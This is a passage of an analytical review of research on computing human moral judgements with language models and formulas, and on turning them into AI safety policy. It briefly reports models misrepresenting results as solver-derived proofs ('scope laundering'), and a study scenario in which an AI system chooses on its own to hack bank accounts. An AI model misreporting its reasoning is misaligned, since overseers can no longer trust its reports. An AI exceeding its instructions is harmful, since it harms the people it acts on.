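Someone who thinks the pothole did most of the damage can open the trace, change 0.5 to 0.2 and get 0.144. A language model that gives a verdict directly can also explain it, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached the verdict. The verdict in the trace has to follow from the listed numbers, although the trace doesn't show where the 0.5 came from.

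In a second design, the language model translates the story into logical statements, such as "the driver intended the contact". A *solver*, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then applies rules such as double effect. The solver may return nothing because of one misplaced bracket, and a single missing statement can reverse its verdict. The formula in the first design turns any numbers into an answer, and a slightly wrong rating usually makes that answer only slightly wrong.

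### Queues, windows and cannonballs

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine language models with moral psychology, but it did not use a formula. It collected 148 short stories in which someone might break a rule. Of these, 66 were about jumping a queue, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property for money or under threat, and 28 about "cannonballing" into a pool at a summer camp. The researchers made up the camp's rule, so nobody could have learned its exceptions in advance. People in the United States said whether breaking the rule was acceptable in each story. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would let someone skip to the front of a queue because their flight leaves in three hours.

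Jin and colleagues asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, what the rule was for, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose, before asking for its verdict. These questions raised accuracy only from 64.4% to 66.1%, when answering "no" every time would have scored 60.8%. They had a larger effect on the kind of mistake InstructGPT made, as the share of its errors that came from sticking to the rule fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. But InstructGPT still combined the answers itself, so there was no formula to inspect.

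Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, used the same stories but took the last step away from the language model. They used GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, and tried three methods:

| Method | Who chooses the features? | What combines them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | A linear regression fitted to people's answers |
| 2 | Researchers, in earlier studies | A linear regression fitted to people's answers |
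| 3 | Researchers, in earlier studies | The earlier studies' own models, where they existed |

In all three methods, GPT-4 read each story and gave every feature a value. For the pool, the features included whether the children in the nearby art tent would be distracted and how much the child needed to jump. GPT-4 answered on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and the researchers converted its answers to numbers from 1 to 4.

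In the third method, the model for property damage compares the stranger's offer with the cost of undoing the damage:

probability of "acceptable" = 1/(1 + e^(−γ × (offer − β × cost)))

Here β is how much the cost counts against the offer, and γ is how sharply opinion changes as one overtakes the other. Suppose a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all his neighbour's windows, and GPT-4 estimates that new windows cost $3,000. With amounts in thousands of dollars and invented values of 0.5 for γ and 1 for β, the probability is 0.27. If GPT-4 had estimated the cost at $1,000, the probability would have been 0.5. For queues, the third method used a network of conditional preferences. For the pool, which had no model of its own, the researchers used a regression.

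The table gives two scores for each system. Accuracy is how often it agreed with the majority, and average error is the gap between its predicted probability and the share of people who found the act acceptable.

| System | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 with Jin and colleagues' questions | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| Method 1 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Method 2 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
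| Method 3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Earlier studies' models, with features rated by people | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Jin and colleagues' questions, which had helped InstructGPT a little, made GPT-4 worse. The neurosymbolic methods were no more accurate than GPT-4 alone, but their average error was about a third as large. The two scores can differ because accuracy measures only whether a system agrees with the majority. If 60% of people accept an act and a system is certain that it is acceptable, the system agrees with the majority but has an error of 0.4.

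The smaller error may have little to do with the features. The regressions were fitted to people's answers, which gave them information about how divided opinion usually is, while GPT-4 alone had no such information. Hedged predictions do much better on this error measure. In Jin and colleagues' results, a baseline that always answered "no" had an average error of 0.26, which is lower than GPT-4's. A fairer comparison would use the same regression with GPT-4's own verdict as the only feature. If this regression did equally well, rating the other features would add nothing. The main comparison doesn't include it. The paper also describes no test on stories left out of the fitting, and this omission matters most for the 28 stories about the pool.

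Kwon and colleagues may also have scored the neurosymbolic methods on fewer stories than they used for GPT-4 alone. No whole number out of 148 gives 83.3% or 84.1%, but 105 and 106 out of 126 do.

Their second experiment, which used the story of John and the fishing hook, gives clearer evidence for the formula. GPT-4's own verdicts didn't vary with the number of interested people, and had an accuracy of 50% and an average error of 0.44. When GPT-4 only estimated the features and the universalisation formula computed the verdict, accuracy was perfect and the error fell to 0.13. When people estimated the features instead, the error was 0.06. The formula was designed for this story, though, and most moral problems have no such formula. Kwon and colleagues also point out that nobody has worked out how a system should choose between formulas for a new case.

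GPT-4's estimates predicted people's verdicts less well than people's own estimates did, because GPT-4's were more accurate. It predicted that the fish would be fine up to the limit and collapse beyond it, as the experimenters intended, while people expected things to get worse as the limit approached. People also often overestimated the cost of repairing property, whereas GPT-4 was close to the real cost. A system therefore needs the estimates people would make, mistakes included, if it is meant to predict their verdicts, but correct estimates if it is meant to reach good verdicts.

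### Learning which contexts matter

Kwon and colleagues mostly relied on features that researchers had already identified. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues built COMETH, a system that looks for such features in people's verdicts. They wrote 300 one-sentence scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. Each of the 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so about 17 people judged each scenario.

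One scenario reads "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Of the 17 people who judged it, 10 supported the farmer, 4 were neutral and 3 blamed him. COMETH processes it as follows:

1. *Find the action.* A language model shortens the sentence to something like "to shoot", and a clustering program groups it with similar actions.
2. *Find the context.* Within each action, COMETH groups scenarios that received similar verdicts. It measures the difference between two sets of verdicts by adding up p × log(p/q) over the three answers, where p is an answer's share in the scenario and q is its share in the group. A scenario joins the closest group if the total is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new one. The farmer's total is about 0.06 for a group with 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame.
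3. *Describe the context.* A language model reads the groups and lists five features for each, such as "armed attacker", without using moral words. It then marks which features each scenario has.
4. *Predict.* COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to choose a group for a scenario, and returns that group's most common answer.

COMETH narrowly put the farmer in the right group. Its scores, converted into probabilities, give 0.38 for that group and 0.28 for the next most likely one.

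The first step was unnecessary for these scenarios. Clustering the original sentences scored 0.98, where 1 means a perfect match with the six intended actions, and clustering the language models' summaries scored at most 0.90. Morlat and colleagues caution that their sentences are unusually uniform.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the same language models gave verdicts directly. The three open models were Mistral with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), Llama with 8 billion and Qwen with 80 billion. But a table in their supplement lists a match rate of 44% to 46% for Qwen alone, depending on the prompt, and an average of 44% for all three models.

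The difference seems to come from unusable replies, in which a model didn't choose one of the three answers. With one prompt, Llama gave no usable reply to any of the euthanasia scenarios, yet the table lists its agreement as 100%. The table therefore appears to count unusable replies as agreement, and subtracting them brings the average down to 30%. By this calculation, Mistral agreed with the majority 28% of the time and Llama only 16%. Picking one of the three answers at random would agree with the majority a third of the time. Much of COMETH's advantage comes from the two smaller models' failure to answer in the required format.

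Qwen always gave a usable reply, so it allows a better comparison. COMETH raised its average from 45% to 59%, but not for every action:

| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH also used information that Qwen alone lacked. It learned its weights from people's verdicts on other scenarios. The language model also seems to have chosen the features after reading all the scenarios sorted by verdict, including those later used for testing. Some features, such as "firewood from neighbor", are so specific that they may describe only one or two scenarios. Morlat and colleagues tested no frontier model, so it isn't known whether COMETH would improve on the verdicts of a model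 much stronger than Qwen.

### Misread stories

If the language model misreads a story, the formula can't correct the error. Jin and colleagues found that InstructGPT's explanations left out 38.5% of the people who would be affected by breaking the rule, such as those waiting in a queue. A formula that adds up everyone's gains and losses would then leave these people out of its total.

In the dyadic formula, mixing up the agent and the patient is worse than missing a bystander. Suppose the driver who swerves has a vulnerability of 0.3 and the cyclist has an intentionality of 0.4. If the language model mislabels the cyclist as the agent and the driver as the patient, the product falls from 0.36 to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, and the trace shows the cyclist as the one to blame.

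Language models can also add facts. In one of COMETH's scenarios, a father steals food to feed his starving children, with no further detail. The language model marked the scenario as happening during a disaster and as involving neighbours, warehouses, fruit from a stall, snacks from a cafeteria and "winter essentials". Morlat and colleagues present this marking as sensible, but a reader of the trace can see that it isn't. Making such errors visible is a reason to have a trace, though it helps only if somebody reads it.

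Wording can affect ratings even when the facts stay the same. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a person buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, and feels either joy or remorse. Seven language models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, Qwen with 8 billion parameters, positive emotions raised the average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15.

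Saim and Jiang also used sets that mixed reasonable and unreasonable claims, such as expecting dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary or because the speaker cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to every claim in a set reversed the order of the reasonable and unreasonable ones in up to 20% of cases. The effects were much weaker in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so larger models may mostly avoid the problem.

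An emotion can be morally relevant, since someone who feels remorse may have a better character than someone who feels none. Remorse did raise acceptability, even though it is a negative emotion. But human annotators didn't show the models' systematic shifts, so a system that predicts people's verdicts shouldn't either.

### Whose ratings?

The answers in Jin and colleagues' study came from people in the United States, and 79 of COMETH's 101 participants were French or Spanish. A language model's ratings don't come from any particular population. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that training mostly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that this skew may persist in multilingual models. It also describes earlier work in which models adapted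 their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

A modeller who wants a particular community's judgement could ask its members for ratings or tell the language model to answer as a member would. The second method, called *persona prompting*, is much cheaper but may produce a stereotype. Suppose people in one community rate a caged turkey's vulnerability at 0.4 and people in another rate it at 0.6, while the personas' ratings are 0.2 and 0.8. If α is 1 and everything else is equal, the formula should make factory farming 1.5 times as wrong in the second community as in the first, but the personas' ratings make it 4 times as wrong.

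Stereotyped ratings would also distort α, which is supposed to measure the community's sensitivity. If a persona's ratings span twice the range of real members' ratings on a log scale, a modeller who fits the formula to the members' real verdicts will get half the correct α, and the community will seem less sensitive than it is. The modeller could catch this by comparing the persona's ratings with those of a small sample of members before estimating α or k.

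Even accurate averages can hide disagreement within a community. The farmer's neighbours might all give the same ratings for his intention and the stranger's vulnerability but still split 10 to 4 to 3 in their verdicts, as COMETH's participants did. A formula that returns one number can't show that split. COMETH stores the whole distribution of verdicts for each context, but its main test measures only whether it picked the majority answer.

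### How errors grow

Small errors in the ratings become larger errors in a product. If all three of the driver's ratings are 10% too high, they become 0.88, 0.99 and 0.55, and wrongness rises from 0.36 to 0.48. In general, the result is multiplied by 1.1 three times and then raised to the power α:

| Rule | Error when every input is 10% too high |
|---|---|
| Average of the three inputs | 10% |
| Product, α = 0.5 | 15% |
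| Product, α = 1 | 33% |
| Product, α = 2 | 77% |

If a system forbids every act with a wrongness above 0.4, the overrated swerve is forbidden and the correctly rated one isn't.

These figures apply when all the ratings are off in the same direction. If each rating is typically off by 10% but the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error in the product is about 17% when α is 1 and 35% when α is 2. Averaging several of the language model's answers would reduce random errors further, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the answers share.

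A shift in a rating changes the wrongness by a larger proportion when the rating is low. The largest shift that Saim and Jiang found was 0.2, on a 1 to 7 scale converted to run from 0 to 1. They measured acceptability, not the inputs to a formula, but if emotional wording shifted a causality rating as much, it could turn 0.2 into 0.4 and double the wrongness. The same shift would turn 0.8 into 1 and raise the wrongness by only a quarter.

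### Does the rating already contain the verdict?

If a language model's overall judgement of an act influenced each of its ratings, the ratings would all err in the same direction. If a model that judges the driver to have acted wrongly also rated his action as more intentional, the cyclist as more vulnerable and the swerve as more decisive, the formula would only restate the model's own verdict in the form of a calculation.

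Recent research on the inner workings of language models gives some reason to worry about this. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied *attention heads*, components that pass information from one word to another, in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and copied a head's output from one phrase to the other to measure how much the model's judgement changed.

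They compared moral pairs with pairs about prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. The heads they had picked out for moral judgements carried the same share of the effect for both kinds when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and nearly the same share when it didn't (0.90). Without that word, the same heads carried an equal share of the effect for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question.

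That last result is the most relevant to the dyadic formula. If the same heads respond to a broken wrist and to a wrongful act, a model's rating of the cyclist's suffering may not be independent of its judgement of the driver. This is an inference, because Liga and colleagues tested good-or-bad judgements of short phrases, not numerical ratings of vulnerability or causality. The heads also explain only part of the moral judgement. Removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in an existing set by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

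Yu and colleagues instead emphasise the separation between moral concerns. They gave 14 open models stories about violations of each of the five concerns of moral foundations theory. For each concern, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average for the others to get a direction in the space of possible activity. These directions also picked out the matching posts in a human-labelled set of online posts. Pushing a model's activity along one of these directions shifted its moral answers predictably.

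They take this as support for moral foundations theory over accounts based only on harm, such as the dyadic theory. But a model has to distinguish treason from incest to interpret stories about either, whatever makes people condemn them. When Liga and colleagues asked their models which kind of standard a phrase involved, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time, yet they used largely the same heads to judge every kind. Separate directions for loyalty and purity are therefore compatible with a shared process of evaluation, and neither finding about language models shows how people reach their verdicts.

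A modeller can test, without looking inside the language model, whether its moral verdict influences its causality ratings. One test uses the story of a driver who crashes while hurrying home to hide cocaine. If the causality rating rises when the cocaine is added, although the road, the speed and the crash stay the same, the verdict has probably influenced the rating. Asking for each rating in a separate conversation, with no mention of morality, might reduce this influence.

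In a system that predicts people's judgements, some leakage of disapproval into the ratings may even help, since people's ratings leak too. But then the modeller must not count the same disapproval again in the formula. If the driver's cocaine use raises the causality rating from 0.5 to 0.6, and the modeller also raises k by 20% for the driver's bad character, the calculated wrongness rises by 44% instead of 20%.

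### From text to logic

Translating a story into logic replaces ratings with statements that are either present or absent, and here too the translation is the weak point. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this on confidentiality agreements in *Know Your Limits*. Five language models had to decide whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it or did neither. They answered directly in one condition, translated the text into logic for the Z3 solver in another, and in a third worked from the same logic and reported the result themselves.

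Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1% when it answered directly, 74.5% with the solver and 83.0% when it reasoned from the logic without the solver. All five models scored lower with the solver than when they reasoned from the logic themselves. Wang and colleagues explain that the models fill gaps with unstated assumptions, which a solver can't do. For example, a clause may limit the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. It doesn't follow that use is limited to purposes stated in the agreement, because the information may have been disclosed for another purpose.

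Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes presented results as the product of formal reasoning when those results disagreed with the solver's. They call this *scope laundering*, and it occurred in all five models. A moral verdict produced this way would come with a trace that only looks like a proof. The system therefore has to run the solver itself and take the verdict from the solver's output.

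A missing statement is more dangerous in a moral system than in Wang and colleagues' test. Their solver answers "neither" when it has too little information, but the rules for the trolley cases permit whatever they don't forbid. If the language model leaves out that the bystander grabs the man on the footbridge and that the train hits him, the solver finds no battery. If the model also leaves out the man's death, the solver permits the throw. A safer system would have a third answer, "not enough information", and would list the facts it needs before it permits anything.

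### When a solver helps

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, tested language models on written rules about taxes, airline baggage, housing and immigration. The models either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which a solver then ran. With a few examples to follow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got these scores out of 100 on the hardest cases:

| Task | Direct answer | Prolog program |
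|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 6.2 | 85.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Housing law, yes or no | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| Amount of tax owed | 41.2 | 21.6 |
| Tax law, yes or no | 70.0 | 28.7 |

Each task had only 28 to 80 hard cases, so small differences mean little. The pattern also depends on the model. GPT-5.1, for example, did better on immigration appeals when it answered directly (71.5 against 61.4). Most wrong answers from Prolog came from programs that ran normally but had the rules or facts wrong, so running without an error doesn't show that the translation is right.

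He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found a similar split with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. On puzzles in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, writing a program for a solver raised the model's score from 28.2% to 71.7%. On problems that required drawing conclusions from everyday facts, doing so lowered its score from 81.8% to 27.4%. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem requires a search through many possibilities but little unstated knowledge.

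Most of the moral cases that psychologists study need only a few steps of reasoning but a great deal of unstated knowledge. The footbridge case, for example, depends on knowledge about trains, bodies and consent. A solver would apply the rules to it consistently, but is unlikely to make the verdict more accurate. A solver would be more useful for dividing responsibility in a committee of fifty people with unequal votes. The facts fit in a small table, but finding the fewest votes that would have to change before one member became decisive can mean searching a huge number of combinations.

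## Turning a model of judgement into AI policy

An AI system that can compute how wrong people would find an act could also use the result to decide what to do. Varshney proposes using the dyadic theory to write safety policies for AI systems. He doesn't test the proposals, build a system that follows them, or compare them with existing policies.

### Asking who could suffer

Developers often write safety policies as lists of things an AI system must not do, such as answering questions about explosives or writing malicious code. Varshney objects that no list can anticipate every harm. He proposes policies that specify whom they protect and what counts as suffering for them. For each request, the system would then assess who could suffer, how badly, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

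Suppose a man asks an AI system to find his former partner's new address so that he can return her belongings. A list of banned topics such as explosives and malware doesn't cover this request, and a ban on looking up addresses would also block a courier with a parcel to deliver. A policy that has the system first consider who could be harmed directs its attention to the woman, who may have moved to get away from him.

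This works only if the system notices the woman, whom the man mentions only as the owner of some belongings. The system would have to find the morally relevant facts in what he says and recognise when it needs to know more. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Almost all of them used stories in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made models find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

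Harms without an obvious victim are also difficult. Varshney puts the vulnerability of a corporation at effectively zero, so a request for help defrauding one would seem almost harmless, though a list of prohibited requests could forbid it.

### Ranking two duties

The request for the address sets a duty to help the man against a duty to protect the woman. Varshney would compute the wrongness of each harm and give priority to preventing the worse one. His formula, W = k × (A × P × H)^α, has no term for benefits, so the help that the man loses has to count as a harm to him. With invented ratings from 0 to 1, the two choices compare as follows:

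| Choice | Person harmed | Intentionality (A) | Vulnerability (P) | Causality (H) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The man | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| Give the address | The woman | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.072 |

H is 0.9 for refusing because the man will almost certainly go without the address, and 0.1 for complying because most people who make such a request would do no harm. If k is the same for both and α is 1, refusing is four times as wrong as complying, so the system gives him the address. The formula has no variable for how bad each outcome would be, although one is an undelivered box of books and the other is a possible assault.

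A modeller could use k to represent severity. With a k of 10 for violence and 1 for inconvenience, giving the address scores 0.72 and refusing scores 0.288, so the system refuses. But if α is 2, the scores become 0.052 and 0.083, and the system gives him the address. The ranking therefore depends on six ratings, two values of k and a value of α, and a mistake in any of them can reverse it.

The ratings for intentionality are also doubtful. The system does not intend to harm the woman, so A could be 0 in her row, and giving out her address would then be blameless whatever the man did next.

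Varshney suggests three ways to handle a conflict after ranking the duties. The system can meet the more important duty first, for example by asking the woman whether she wants any contact before it helps the man. It can pass the decision to a human reviewer. If it has to disappoint the man, it can explain its reasons before it acts, so that the refusal doesn't look like a last-minute choice to thwart him. He proposes the same methods for other conflicts, such as when a policy requires a system both to defer to people and to decide for itself.

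Asking the woman first is sensible whichever duty ranks higher, so in this case asking is more useful than the calculation. It also fits another of Varshney's recommendations, that a system should take the initiative only when users have agreed to delegate. He worries that making too many choices for people turns them from agents into patients.

### Do people see AI as a villain?

In his proposals, Varshney assumes that people see AI systems as having a great deal of agency and almost no capacity to suffer. He argues that this perception, combined with typecasting, makes an AI system the "ultimate villain".

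Surveys support the part about suffering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans about the AI systems they used daily, and 66% rated the systems' capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero. People may still allow for some kind of inner life. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most Americans allowed some possibility that language models are conscious.

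The part about agency is weaker. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an earlier study of eight real systems, including Siri and the humanoid robot Sophia, in which people saw less agency in each system than in a frog. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), the ability to act with purpose and intent was the lowest-rated social ability, with respondents split almost evenly among agreeing, disagreeing and staying neutral. Most respondents had chatbots in mind, so systems that carry out long tasks on their own might score higher.

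If perceived agency made AI systems look like villains, people who saw more agency in them should also blame them more. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak correlation of 0.12 between the two, compatible with no relationship. But their participants rated the agency of familiar AI systems rather than the ones they were judging.

### Who gets the blame

Blame depends heavily on who decided to do harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In some versions, a malicious user ordered the hack. In others, he asked only for quick money, and the system chose to hack the bank. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100:

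| Version | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| AI system chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hack, and the developer had ignored warnings from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI system chooses the hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the system chose the hack, participants blamed the user less if the scenario mentioned a negligent developer, even though the user in that version had also gone shopping and left the system unsupervised. Mentioning the developer did not significantly reduce blame for the system. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly for ignoring test results and for failing to test properly, so a company can't expect to escape blame by not looking for problems.

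Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI system told a man to make money and he chose to hack the bank. People rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that made the same choice. They blamed the AI system, but they blamed the man more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as the ultimate villain.

Varshney expects that people who can't punish an AI system will look for an accountable human, such as its developer. He recommends naming one identifiable person, so that responsibility isn't diluted across an organisation. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign an AI system's share of the blame. Their participants acted as jurors and divided fault among a victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then divided the fault again after learning that the law can't hold an AI system at fault.

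In one case, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, and it leaked. Three jurors started with the same percentages and ended with different ones:

| Juror | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | Excluded |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | Excluded |
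| Third juror, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | Excluded |

The first juror moved all of the system's fault to the company, and the second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third moved fault onto the author and the editor and reduced the company's share. Under a rule that deducts a victim's share of fault from compensation, the third juror's change would cut the author's payment for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

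Thirty-six percent of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. In 73% of the verdicts that blamed it, some of its share later went to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% if proportional increases like the second juror's don't count. The study had no comparison group of jurors who simply answered twice, so ordinary changes of mind may explain part of the shift.

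Naming a responsible person in advance might keep blame away from victims, but it could also create a scapegoat. Researchers call this risk the *moral crumple zone* when the blame falls on the nearest human operator. The named person needs enough authority to delay a release or switch the system off.

### From description to prescription

Varshney says his framework can guide AI systems as well as describe people. But a finding that people judge one act more harshly than another doesn't show which act a system should avoid. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that AI systems ought to follow public opinion or that public opinion is usually right, and Varshney argues for neither.

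The difference matters wherever human judgement is flawed. Suppose an engineer can fix either a fault that endangers one user or one that endangers a hundred. If a system copies the dilution of concern in Varshney's formula and α is 2, it gives the hundred users a combined weight one hundredth that of the single user, so it recommends helping the single user.

Varshney doesn't want AI policy to copy every feature of human moral judgement. He calls the Knobe effect a bias that policymakers should counteract, and he recommends presenting victims as specific people rather than as an abstraction. These may be good corrections, but the equations describe biased and sound judgements in the same way, so telling them apart requires a separate standard of right and wrong.

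### Explaining a failure

Varshney also wants developers to reduce how much intent people perceive in AI systems. Before anything goes wrong, they can govern the system with fixed, automatic rules and be open about its limits. After a failure, they can apologise, acknowledge the harm and explain how the system's constraints led to it. He describes this as the intervention do(A = 0), which turns a moral wrong into a "systemic error".

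Such an explanation can inform the public. If an AI system deletes a company's files because it misreads a folder name, customers who suspect malice will worry about the wrong thing. An accurate explanation helps them see that they should keep backups and limit what the system can delete.

But A is the intent that observers perceive, so a false explanation lowers W as much as a true one if people believe it. Developers may also be able to lower A without an explanation, by changing a chatbot's manner without necessarily making it safer. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a chatbot's persistent questions about users' feelings made it seem more intentional.

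A true explanation can also mislead. In Carro and Lagnado's last version, the developer could truthfully say that the system had no malice toward anyone, while leaving out the inadequate testing. With A at 0, the formula would yield no wrong, though participants gave that developer the most blame. A fairer account would treat the developer as a second agent and disclose what the developer knew, which tests it ran and what it could have prevented. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness suits this better than W because it doesn't require intent.

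### Should AI imitate human judgement?

A developer who wants to predict public reaction to an accident needs a model that reproduces people's judgements, including their biases. Such a model can also help a system explain its decisions in terms that people recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had some success with a model by Malle and others, which ranks people who unintentionally caused harm according to whether they had a duty to prevent it and whether they could have. In 84% of comparisons, the higher-ranked party got at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault.

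An AI system can predict human verdicts without adopting them. Kanwal and colleagues argue in *Bounded Morality* that human judgements reflect limited time, information and computing capacity, so a system that imitates them may inherit those limits. They would prefer AI systems to consider more people and look further ahead as the systems' capacity grows. A system with enough capacity wouldn't need to merge a hundred endangered users into one patient.

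But extra capacity helps only a system with the right objective, and Kanwal and colleagues take the objective as given. If developers have to learn it from human judgements, they face the problem of imitation again. Kanwal and colleagues call the implications for AI "primarily diagnostic rather than prescriptive".

People's stated reasons may be a poor guide to that objective. Some of Nguyen's jurors learned that a victim with 50% of the fault would receive nothing. One of them then reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Few jurors moved the victim's share across such a threshold, but a system trained on this juror's explanation would learn nothing about the effect on compensation, which probably prompted the change.

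Snoswell and colleagues object to treating any single verdict as the correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Of the papers they surveyed, 75% compared models with a reference verdict, while only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They recommend testing whether a model's judgements are reasonable, consistent and well argued, and whether users can steer it towards different ethical outlooks. Under that approach, refusing to find the woman's address and offering to pass on a message could both be acceptable, whereas a test that rewarded only the majority's choice would mark one of them wrong.
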